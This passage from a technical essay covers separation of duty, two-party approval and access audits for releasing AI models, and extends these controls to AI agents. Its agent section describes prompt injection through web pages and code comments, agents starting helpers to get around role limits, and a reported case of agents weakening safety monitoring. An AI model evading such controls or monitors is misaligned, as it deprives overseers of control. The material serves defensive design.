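- `sod` stops anyone from holding both of two roles.
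- `sodMax` limits how many roles from a list one person may hold.
- `roleMax` limits how many people may hold a role, which the ANSI standard leaves out.
- `rolePre` requires one role before another, such as a security-training role before a database administrator role.

The constraint smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2) forbids a person from holding two of the roles, whereas Casbin's `sodMax` sets the largest number a person may hold. The equivalent `sodMax` is therefore 1, and an administrator who copied the 2 across would let anyone hold two of the three roles.

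Casbin checks its constraints whenever a role assignment changes, and does not load a configuration that already violates one. But the constraints apply only to roles, so they don't cover permissions that an administrator gives directly to a user.

Other products are less strict about conflicts that already exist. Ethyca enforces static exclusion when an administrator assigns a role, and it includes inherited roles in the check. But an administrator can turn enforcement off, for instance during a migration, and any conflicting assignments made while it is off remain after it is turned back on.

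Microsoft Entra, an account management service, grants access in bundles called access packages. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* explains how to mark one package as incompatible with another. Suppose the developer offers Trainer and Approver packages and lists Trainer as incompatible on the Approver package. A Trainer then can't request Approver, and an administrator can't assign it to them. But an Approver can still request Trainer, because each rule works in only one direction. To prevent this, the developer has to add the opposite rule to the Trainer package.

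The new rule also lets people who already have both packages keep them, although they can't request them again once they lose them. Microsoft provides a list of these people, which somebody has to review.

For exceptional cases, Microsoft suggests creating a third package that contains the access from both. This recreates the Research Lead problem, but the administrator creates the overlap on purpose and gives it a name that approvers and auditors will notice. Microsoft suggests that such a package could expire sooner than others or be reviewed more often.

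*Segregation of Duties* describes four ways that midPoint, Evolveum's identity management program, can respond to a conflict between roles. The program can refuse the new role, remove the old one, ask a manager to approve the combination, or only record the conflict. Recording suits a company that adopts a rule before it can comply. In Evolveum's example, a company decides developers should no longer test products but must first change employment contracts, so it marks the conflicts and works through them.

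midPoint ignores the dates on which assignments are valid. If Ann is a Trainer from Monday to Wednesday and an Approver from Thursday to Sunday, midPoint still treats this as a conflict. Evolveum lists this as a limitation, but for a release it is an advantage, because it catches some of the people who would otherwise change roles between two steps.

Some products weaken the rule or limit what it covers. An older NetIQ document describes letting the person who starts a conflicting assignment override the rule by writing a justification, so the rule depends on that person's restraint. Okta's *Enforce Separation of Duties for Entitlements* describes rules about combinations of access within an app. Such rules would not cover someone who administers storage in one system and encryption keys in another.

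Support for session exclusion seems harder to find. RootAsRole, a Linux tool for dividing up an administrator's powers, supports static but not yet dynamic exclusion, according to its *Static/Dynamic Separation of Duties notion*. Apache Directory supports both.

### Approval by a second person

AWS also sells a form of two-party control, which it calls multi-party approval. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, it has three steps:

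1. Someone with the necessary permission attempts a protected operation. AWS holds the operation and emails a team of approvers.
2. The approvers look up who asked, for which operation, from which account, and with what comments. Each of them approves or rejects it.
3. If enough of them approve, AWS runs the operation immediately with the requester's permissions, provided the requester still has them.

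AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that a team has at least three approvers and that at least two must approve a request. Requests expire after 24 hours, and a lack of response counts as a rejection. An administrator can't add an approver alone, because the existing team must approve any change to its membership. A developer should still find out whether a requester may be one of the approvers, since a threshold of two would then require approval from only one other person.

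AWS's approvers agree to a single operation, and AWS carries out exactly that operation. This is stricter than a control like Anthropic's, under which a colleague authorizes a period of access to the weights.

An identity administrator could originally reset the approvers' passwords, vote in their names and so supply all the approvals alone. In February 2026, AWS began emailing each approver a six-digit code that they must enter to vote (AWS, 2026). The control now depends partly on whoever administers the company's email, so that person should not also administer the approvers' accounts.

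The service's main limit is its coverage. In January, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) listed four protected operations for its European cloud, all involving access to backups. In April, AWS (2026) added the import of root certificates, which determine whose digital signatures a payment system trusts. Neither list included reading a file from ordinary storage, so a developer that wants a second person to authorize each copy of the weights has to build that control itself.

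GitHub, a service that stores code and runs automated jobs on it, can require approval before a job deploys software. Until October 2023, reviewers could approve deployments they had started themselves. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option to prevent this, which an administrator has to switch on. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, only one of the listed reviewers needs to approve, and administrators can bypass the rules by default.

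Even with the right settings, GitHub compares the approver only with the person who started the deployment. If Cleo starts the deployment of a checkpoint that Ann trained, Ann can approve it, so the developer still has to check the log for that checkpoint.

GitHub can also withhold passwords and keys from a job until somebody approves it. If these include the credentials for the serving machines, an unapproved job can't reach those machines. This protection is weaker when jobs run on a company's own machines, where GitHub warns that they aren't isolated from each other.

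### Signed approvals

The last check happens when a serving machine loads a model. The machine can look up the checkpoint's hash in the approval log, but then anyone who can write to the log could insert an approval. Digital signatures remove this weakness. The Approver signs the hash with a private key, and the serving machine verifies the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature on one hash is not valid for any other.

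The machine can enforce the three-person policy by requiring three signatures on the same hash, one each for the training record, the evaluation results and the approval, and checking that the three keys belong to three different people. If an automated service signs for everyone with a single key, the signatures show only that the service ran.

Many companies already check a program's signature before Kubernetes starts it. This check usually doesn't cover the model weights, which the program loads from storage after it starts, so the program has to check the weights itself.

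A few powerful permissions let their holders bypass these checks. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes one, `nodes/proxy`, which lets its holder run commands inside the programs on a machine, bypassing the audit log and the checks that Kubernetes makes before it starts a program. The permission is easy to underestimate because its "get" form, which normally means read-only access, is enough to run these commands. Someone with this permission on a serving machine could change what users receive after every signature check has passed, so the developer should count that person as a Deployer.

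### How people get more access than the rules allow

Most failures don't need a clever attacker. They come from convenient arrangements that nobody compared with the separation rules.

**Permissions outside roles.** Staff may give somebody access directly instead of through a role, as at Dresdner Bank. Microsoft offers a report that lists application roles assigned outside access packages, for example by a global administrator.

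Engineers often have an ordinary account and a second one for administrative work. This is good security practice, but it can let one engineer hold two mutually exclusive roles. Kubernetes identifies users by name, so a new account with the same name as a deleted one inherits any rights that nobody removed. A personnel number attached to every account identifies its owner more reliably than a name.

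**Shared service accounts.** A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If Ann and Ben both use one called release-bot, the log will show release-bot as the author of everything they do through it. The log should also record who started each job, and the approval system should reject approvals from service accounts.

A job can have broader rights than the person who starts it. In Kubernetes, which divides a cluster into namespaces, anyone who may start programs in a namespace can run them as any service account there, and so has all of those accounts' permissions. The standard "edit" role includes this ability. If training jobs and release-bot share a namespace, every Trainer who can start jobs can also act as a Deployer, although no list of roles shows it. The Kubernetes documentation recommends separate namespaces for work that needs different levels of trust.

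**Exceptions without an end date.** Ben gets the approve permission while Cleo is on leave and still has it a year later. Every exception, including emergency access that suspends the rules, should expire automatically unless someone decides to renew it.

### An audit that counts people

Since each product checks only the access it manages, a developer also needs a regular audit across all of its systems. The audit has six steps:

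1. List every account in every system that can affect a model, including those of contractors and cloud providers' staff.
2. Match each account to the people who can use it. A service account belongs to everyone who knows its password or can start a job that runs as that account.
3. Collect each account's permissions from roles, groups, direct grants and exceptions.
4. Add the permissions that people could give themselves without anyone's consent, such as the roles an access administrator could self-assign. Repeat this until the lists stop growing.
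5. Combine the permissions of all the accounts each person can use.
6. Test the combined permissions against each separation policy.

If acc(u) is the set of accounts that person u can use, and perm(a) is the set of permissions of account a, then the person's permissions are

P(u) = the union of perm(a) over all a in acc(u).

The developer then tests each policy as Li and colleagues define it, by looking for k − 1 people who together have all the permissions it covers.

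In a hypothetical company with five accounts, the release-bot account supplies the decryption key and opens an approved model to users, while a separate system delivers the encrypted files.

| Account | People who can use it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ann | Ann | train |
| ann-ops | Ann, when on call | copy stored files |
| ben | Ben | evaluate, and approve (from Cleo's leave last year) |
| cleo | Cleo | approve |
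| release-bot | Cleo, and Ann through her training jobs | deploy, fetch keys |

The company has three policies. The train–approve policy and the three-person policy are the same as before, and a third requires two people to copy stored files and fetch the keys. If the auditor treats each account as a person, all three policies hold. Combining the accounts gives a different picture:

| Person | Combined permissions |
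|---|---|
| Ann | train, copy stored files, deploy, fetch keys |
| Ben | evaluate, approve |
| Cleo | approve, deploy, fetch keys |

| Policy | Counting accounts | Counting people |
|---|---|---|
| ssod({train, approve}, 2) | Holds | Holds |
| ssod({train, evaluate, approve, deploy}, 3) | Holds | Fails: Ann and Ben have all four |
| ssod({copy stored files, fetch keys}, 2) | Holds | Fails: Ann has both |

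Removing Ben's leftover approve permission would repair the three-person policy, because Ann and Ben could no longer approve anything, but Ann could still copy and decrypt any checkpoint. Moving release-bot to a namespace where Ann can't start jobs would repair both policies, because she would lose the deploy permission and the keys. The company should make both changes, because nobody meant Ben to keep the permission.

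The auditor should also read the record of changes and test all the permissions each person has held since the previous audit, because somebody may have gained and lost a permission between the two audits. This will produce some false alarms, such as Ann's ordinary move from one team to another, but a person can check those against the checkpoint logs. Somebody outside the team that administers access should run the audit, because that team's own permissions are among the most dangerous.

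The audit can't detect a password that Ben lent to Ann, or two people who have agreed to cheat.

### Collusion

The best-known figures on employee fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Each member described the largest case they had worked on, so the sample leans toward serious frauds, and it excludes undiscovered ones.

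Investigators named the main weakness that contributed to each fraud. In 33% of cases the organization lacked internal controls, in 19% somebody overrode the existing controls, and in 18% the main weakness was a lack of management review. Missing and overridden controls account for just over half of the cases, which suggests that a developer should put at least as much effort into making its existing rules impossible to skip as into designing new ones.

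Almost half of the cases, 49%, involved more than one perpetrator:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The cases include many organizations with weak controls and leave out frauds that controls prevented, so they do not show that separation of duty fails half the time. Suppose that 80 employees attempt a fraud alone and 20 attempt one with a colleague, and that separation of duty stops 60 of the first group and none of the second. Half of the 40 successful frauds then involve collusion, even though the control stopped most of the attempts.

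The larger losses are also hard to interpret. ACFE thinks people working together are better able to bypass controls, which is likely. But a large fraud may also need more people, in which case the size of the scheme explains the number of perpetrators.

Many of the accomplices would have been no help in getting around a separation rule. Other employees made up 48% of them, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A customer who pays a bribe can't supply a missing role in the company's access system. Vendors are a greater concern at an AI developer because they include cloud providers.

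### Approval without reading

Two-party control can also fail when both people are honest, if the second person approves everything. Reviewing 30 requests a day at five minutes each takes an Approver two and a half hours. If nearly all the requests are legitimate, the Approver has little reason to keep looking closely.

In laboratory experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in luggage, they miss rare targets more often than common ones. This suggests that an Approver's record of catching common mistakes is a poor predictor of whether they would catch a rare theft. Reading a colleague's justification is a different task, though, so the experiments don't show how often an Approver would miss a bad request.

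A developer can measure its own rate of careless approval by sending Approvers occasional test requests that they should refuse, such as one whose justification doesn't match the files. If an Approver refuses all 20 such requests, their true rate is probably below 14%, because someone who approved 14% of them would refuse all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The test requests have to look like ordinary ones, and the security team has to cancel approved test requests before they take effect.

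AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending a trial request every 90 days to find approvers who have stopped responding. Someone who approves requests without reading them would still pass this test.

Adding a second Approver helps less than it seems to, because each may assume that the other has read the request. If two Approvers each approved half of the bad requests independently, a quarter would get past both, but without that independence the share could be close to half. Asking them different questions works better, for example whether the requester needs the files and whether the amount of data is reasonable. Reducing the number of requests also helps, for instance by giving researchers the restricted access that RAND recommends.

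### How far accounting fraud resembles the risks at an AI developer

The ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. An engineer who sells model weights fits this definition. An executive who approves a model with weak test results to meet a deadline does not, and neither does an employee who leaks weights out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign state. We can therefore learn little from the fraud figures about careless releases or the most capable thieves.

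Fraud also develops more slowly than theft of model weights. The typical fraud in the survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median loss was $104,000. Money is taken a little at a time, and the loss may eventually show up in the accounts. Weights can be stolen in one successful transfer, which leaves the company's own copy in place. Median losses in the survey were 50% lower at organizations that carried out surprise audits, although those organizations probably differ in other ways too. At an AI developer, an audit is useful mainly for finding a dangerous combination of permissions before somebody uses it.

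There is little direct evidence about people who do comparable work. Collusion occurred in 54% of cases at technology companies, compared with 49% overall, but the survey has only about 90 technology cases, so the difference may be chance. Only 15 of the perpetrators worked in research and development.

The findings about ordinary weaknesses probably carry over to AI developers, because controls can be missing or overridden by managers whatever a company makes. The findings about vetting probably carry over too. The victim organizations had run background checks on 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks had found nothing. A developer that relies on vetted custodians to authorize access to weights should expect its vetting to have similar limits, and should keep requiring a second person however thoroughly it has vetted the first.

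## When AI agents hold the roles

The rules so far assume that each session belongs to one human user and that a separation policy counts distinct people. At frontier developers, AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) now write code, launch training runs, grade evaluations and review changes. If a developer treats each agent as another user, one engineer with three agents can satisfy a policy meant for three people.

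### How much of the work agents do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. By October 2026 the share had reached 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

Agents have taken over less of the research. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% a few months earlier, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a September 2026 Reuters story on KSL. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents ran on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

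Agents also check work. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. A year later, an automated Claude reviewer was checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they could be merged.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to review all that code. At the old reviewing speed, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on reviews would now need eight hours.

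An article in the Miami Herald objects that when one model family both writes and checks the code, the old separation between builder and auditor disappears. Whether it does depends on how the developer counts the parties to a task.

### One engineer, two agents

Suppose Ann directs two agents, one in the Trainer role that trains a checkpoint and one in the Evaluator role that tests it. Ben, who is an Approver and a Deployer, reads the results, approves the checkpoint and deploys it. No account holds two of the roles in smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2), so the access system detects no violation. The three-person policy requires three parties, and there are at least three ways to count the parties here.

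If agents count as parties, the two agents and Ben make three. Counting this way is useful against outsiders. An attacker can take control of the training agent by hiding instructions in a web page or software package that it reads, but the evaluating agent will still test the checkpoint. Counting this way is useless against Ann, because she can tell the evaluating agent to stop after one attempt at each task. She can also raise the count by starting another agent.

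Only two people, Ann and Ben, direct the agents, so the release violates the policy. The audit that counts people already reaches this conclusion if the auditor treats each agent as an account that belongs to everyone who can direct it.

Directing an agent includes more than giving it tasks. Let D(a) be the people who can assign work to agent a, change its standing instructions or tools, or use its login. If another agent p started a, the people behind a are

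H(a) = D(a) ∪ H(p),

and if a person started it, H(a) is just D(a). For the audit, each person has the permissions of every agent they are behind.

If one platform engineer can edit the standing instructions of all the agents, that engineer may be able to train, evaluate and deploy a model alone through them. Two-party control on changes to shared instructions would fix this.

Counting people still misses some failures. Suppose Cleo directs the evaluating agent instead of Ann, so that three people take part. If both agents run on the same model, and that model tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the training agent may make the mistake and the evaluating agent may pass it, while Ann and Cleo each trust their own agent. Ann and Cleo might also share a single agent that trains the checkpoint for Ann on Monday and tests it for Cleo on Tuesday. An attacker who takes over that agent controls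 both steps.

The strictest of the three rules counts people and also requires the two agents to run on different models.

| What goes wrong | Count agents | Count people | Count people and require different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann directs both agents and wants her model to pass | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| An attacker takes over one agent that Ann and Cleo share | Caught | Missed | Caught |
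| Both agents run on one model and overlook the same flaw | Missed | Missed | Often caught |
| Ann and Cleo agree to cheat | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A developer should count people, not agents, when checking whether a separation policy holds, because only people can be dishonest in the way the policy was designed to prevent, and because adding agents takes almost no effort. It should also use a separate agent for each step on a checkpoint, which is easy to do. Requiring a different model takes more effort, so it makes most sense where the second agent judges the first one's work.

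### What counts as a different model

Two agents that run on the same weights clearly share a model. It is less clear how to treat two releases from one family, which have different hashes but largely overlapping training data and methods, or a small model trained on a larger one's answers. The lineage records that the developer keeps for per-checkpoint separation will show common ancestors but not common data. Under any strict definition, most of a developer's own models are related.

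A model from another company is more clearly different from the developer's own models, but using it may mean sending unreleased code to a competitor. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, avoids this because it can run on the developer's own machines, though it will probably be weaker than the developer's best model.

A weaker but unrelated model can be a better reviewer than a second copy of the model that did the writing, because the copy may overlook flaws for the same reasons the first one did. Suppose the writing agent leaves ten serious flaws in a month's work. The second copy might overlook six of them and the weaker model four. These numbers are invented, and the comparison could go the other way, so a developer has to test both reviewers on flaws that the writing model really made.

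Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers wrote that code, so the result shows how well Claude finds mistakes that people made and other people missed. Claude might do better or worse on its own mistakes, and the published evidence does not settle which.

The case for using different models is stronger when there is an attacker. Jialiang Chang of the security firm CertiK, quoted in the Miami Herald, warns that a poisoned prompt or a planted code comment could steer what an AI system builds. A comment that deceives the agent writing the code has a good chance of deceiving a reviewer that is a copy of it. If the reviewer is an unrelated model, the attacker has to find wording that deceives both, which is harder but not impossible.

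### Whose name goes in the log

Counting people requires knowing who is responsible for each agent. If Ann's agent uses her login, the log doesn't show whether she or the agent acted. If it uses a shared service account, the log doesn't identify her at all. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the people responsible for it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes two such links. *Ownership* ties an agent to the human responsible for it, and *delegation* gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. For separation of duty, the log should keep both links after they end. Otherwise Ann could transfer her training agent to Cleo the day before the approval, and the log would no longer show that Ann had owned it.

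Shared agents complicate separation of duty. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph. When one person's authorization ends, a shared agent remains accessible as long as another independent chain of authorization is valid. That is sensible for keeping work going, but the people on the revoked chain should still count as having handled every checkpoint the agent handled while they could direct it.

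### Only the roles of the present task

Session exclusion, which limits which roles may be active together, does little against a dishonest person, who can log out and back in under another role. It is much more useful for agents, because the developer can prevent them from choosing their own roles.

Suppose Ann is a Trainer who is sometimes on call as a Storage Administrator. If she starts a training agent under her own login, the agent can also copy or delete any stored checkpoint. It may run day and night, holding these permissions for 168 hours a week when Ann might need them for two. An instruction hidden in text the agent reads, or a misunderstanding, could then lead it to delete months of work. If the system instead opens a session for the agent with only the Trainer role, the agent lacks the permissions to do this.

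The agent must also be unable to switch roles during a session, which the standard's procedure would allow. The person who assigns the task should fix the roles when the session opens, and adding a new role should require a person to start a new session, for example by touching a security key.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends granting access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it, with a person's approval where appropriate, and revoking it when the task ends. Under its recommendations, an agent that delegates part of its task to another agent must pass on only the permission for the resources that part requires.

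Under that rule, if P(a) is the set of permissions of agent a, every helper b that it starts has P(b) ⊆ P(a). The same holds for the helpers' helpers, and so on down the chain, so all the agents descended from Ann's training agent together have no permission that it lacked. For example, if it could not approve a release, none of them can.

Without the rule, a chain of agents can get around session exclusion. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the standard's dynamic separation does not model delegation through several agents. A training agent whose session may not include the Evaluator role could simply start a helper whose session does. Each session has one of the listed roles, and no constraint detects a conflict. To close the gap, the system can count all the sessions behind which the same person stands. Let S(u, c) be the sessions that person u, or any agent that u is behind, has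 opened for work on checkpoint c. The rule is then

|A(S(u, c)) ∩ rs| < n,

where A(S(u, c)) is the set of all roles that have been active in those sessions, including closed ones. Limiting the count to one checkpoint lets Ann run a training agent for one model while she evaluates another. In effect this turns session exclusion into per-checkpoint separation, which is what a release needs.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other ways developers can limit delegation, including a maximum length for the chain, an expiry time, and *group delegation*, which is valid only if several people authorize it. Group delegation suits the few agents that need a sensitive role. For instance, an agent that converts checkpoints for deployment might receive access to readable weights only if two of three custodians agree.

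Agents can also influence each other without passing on permissions. Ann's training agent might send a message asking Cleo's evaluating agent to skip a slow test. If Cleo's agent complies, Ann should count as a party to the evaluation, so the log has to record requests between agents as well as logins. Some harmful combinations of actions occur within a single role, such as reading a weights file and then opening an outside connection. *Bounded Agents* proposes recording the types of action an agent has taken and refusing prohibited combinations.

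No agent should hold a role that lets it change the settings of the systems that monitor it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases, according to ABC News.

### A billion decisions a month

Agents take too many actions for a second person to approve each one. KSL reports that Anthropic screened every action of the agents on its platform before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If people had spent ten seconds on each decision, the company would have needed about 17,000 full-time reviewers. The blocked actions alone came to more than 21,000 that month.

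The screening therefore has to be mostly automatic, and the developer should reserve human consent for a few acts, such as fetching a decryption key or approving a release. Whoever maintains the screen can loosen it for every agent at once. This duty resembles administering the logs, and static exclusion should bar anyone who directs agents with sensitive roles from holding it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publicly tracking oversight of agents, AI's share of the research, and the allocation of computing power. The rate of blocked actions is a start for measuring oversight, but it doesn't show how many actions the screen wrongly let through. Planted test cases, like the fake requests that can reveal a careless Approver, would give a better idea of that number.

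### Agents as reviewers and evaluators

An agent that reviews code or grades an evaluation can help a lot without counting as a separate party, because it reads every line and doesn't get tired by the thirtieth request of the day, as a human reviewer might. Problems arise when its approval replaces a person's.

A developer can avoid this with a one-way rule. An agent's objection holds up a change or a release until a person investigates it, but an agent's approval never reduces the number of people who must agree. The same principle let Ann help Ben with his evaluation. For routine changes to unimportant files, a developer may reasonably decide that one person and one agent are enough, and should then record the policy for those files as *k* = 1.

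Grading needs particular care because the grader is often related to the model under test. A checkpoint should never grade itself, and the agents that train it should have no write access to the grader, its instructions or its results. If a program can check the answers, for example by testing whether code runs correctly, the developer doesn't need a model to grade them. Tests of honesty or judgment usually do need a model grader, and a person should grade a random sample of the same answers to see how often the two disagree.

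Agents are easier to separate than people in one respect. A person remembers the secret test questions, but an agent that keeps no memory between tasks forgets them when its session ends. The questions still survive in the session's transcript and in any notes the agent saved. If the developer later trains a model on agents' transcripts to teach it such work, the questions enter the training data even though nobody leaked them. The developer therefore has to exclude evaluation transcripts from that data.

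### When each agent does only its own part

Dividing work among agents can make the result less safe, even if each agent would have acted well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a project manager and eight coders running on the same Claude model. They repeated the comparison with five models, about 30 times for each arrangement.

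In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test set, which had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which put the average cost at $1,445 or more. The agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

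Teams chose worse than single agents, and the gap was largest for the most capable models:

| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models lost 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on another task.

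Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders kept to their own modules. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, less often noticed that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix it after noticing. These three behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap. The explanation fits the news task less well, because the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap there for only one model.

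Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the project manager, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to look for safety problems. All the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code and may have shared its blind spots. But the researchers did not test reviewers from a different model, so the cause may equally have been that each reviewer looked at only one piece of the program.

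Naming a *safety lead* worked better. The project manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. Across the five models, sepsis teams with a lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification, given to all the coders, raised the gain to 32 points, compared with 24 points for single agents. The combination also worked most reliably in the news task, though with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap.

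The study covers only Claude models. Another Claude model read the transcripts and rated who tested, noticed and fixed what. The sepsis scores come from counting cases in the test set, so they don't depend on a model's judgment.

In a release, a training agent, an evaluating agent and a reviewing agent could each do their part correctly without any of them checking whether the model is safe to deploy. Separation of duty makes this more likely because it deliberately confines each agent to a narrow role. A developer should therefore assign one agent, and one person above it, to examine the release as a whole.

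The lead in the study could both find a problem and change the code to fix it, a combination that separation of duty normally forbids. The lead might be less effective without the power to make changes, since telling coders to report safety concerns to the project manager, who could not edit files, did not reliably close the gap. The developer can let the lead make fixes while the system is under construction and log the lead as one of the checkpoint's trainers. The lead and everyone who directs it are then barred from evaluating or approving that checkpoint.
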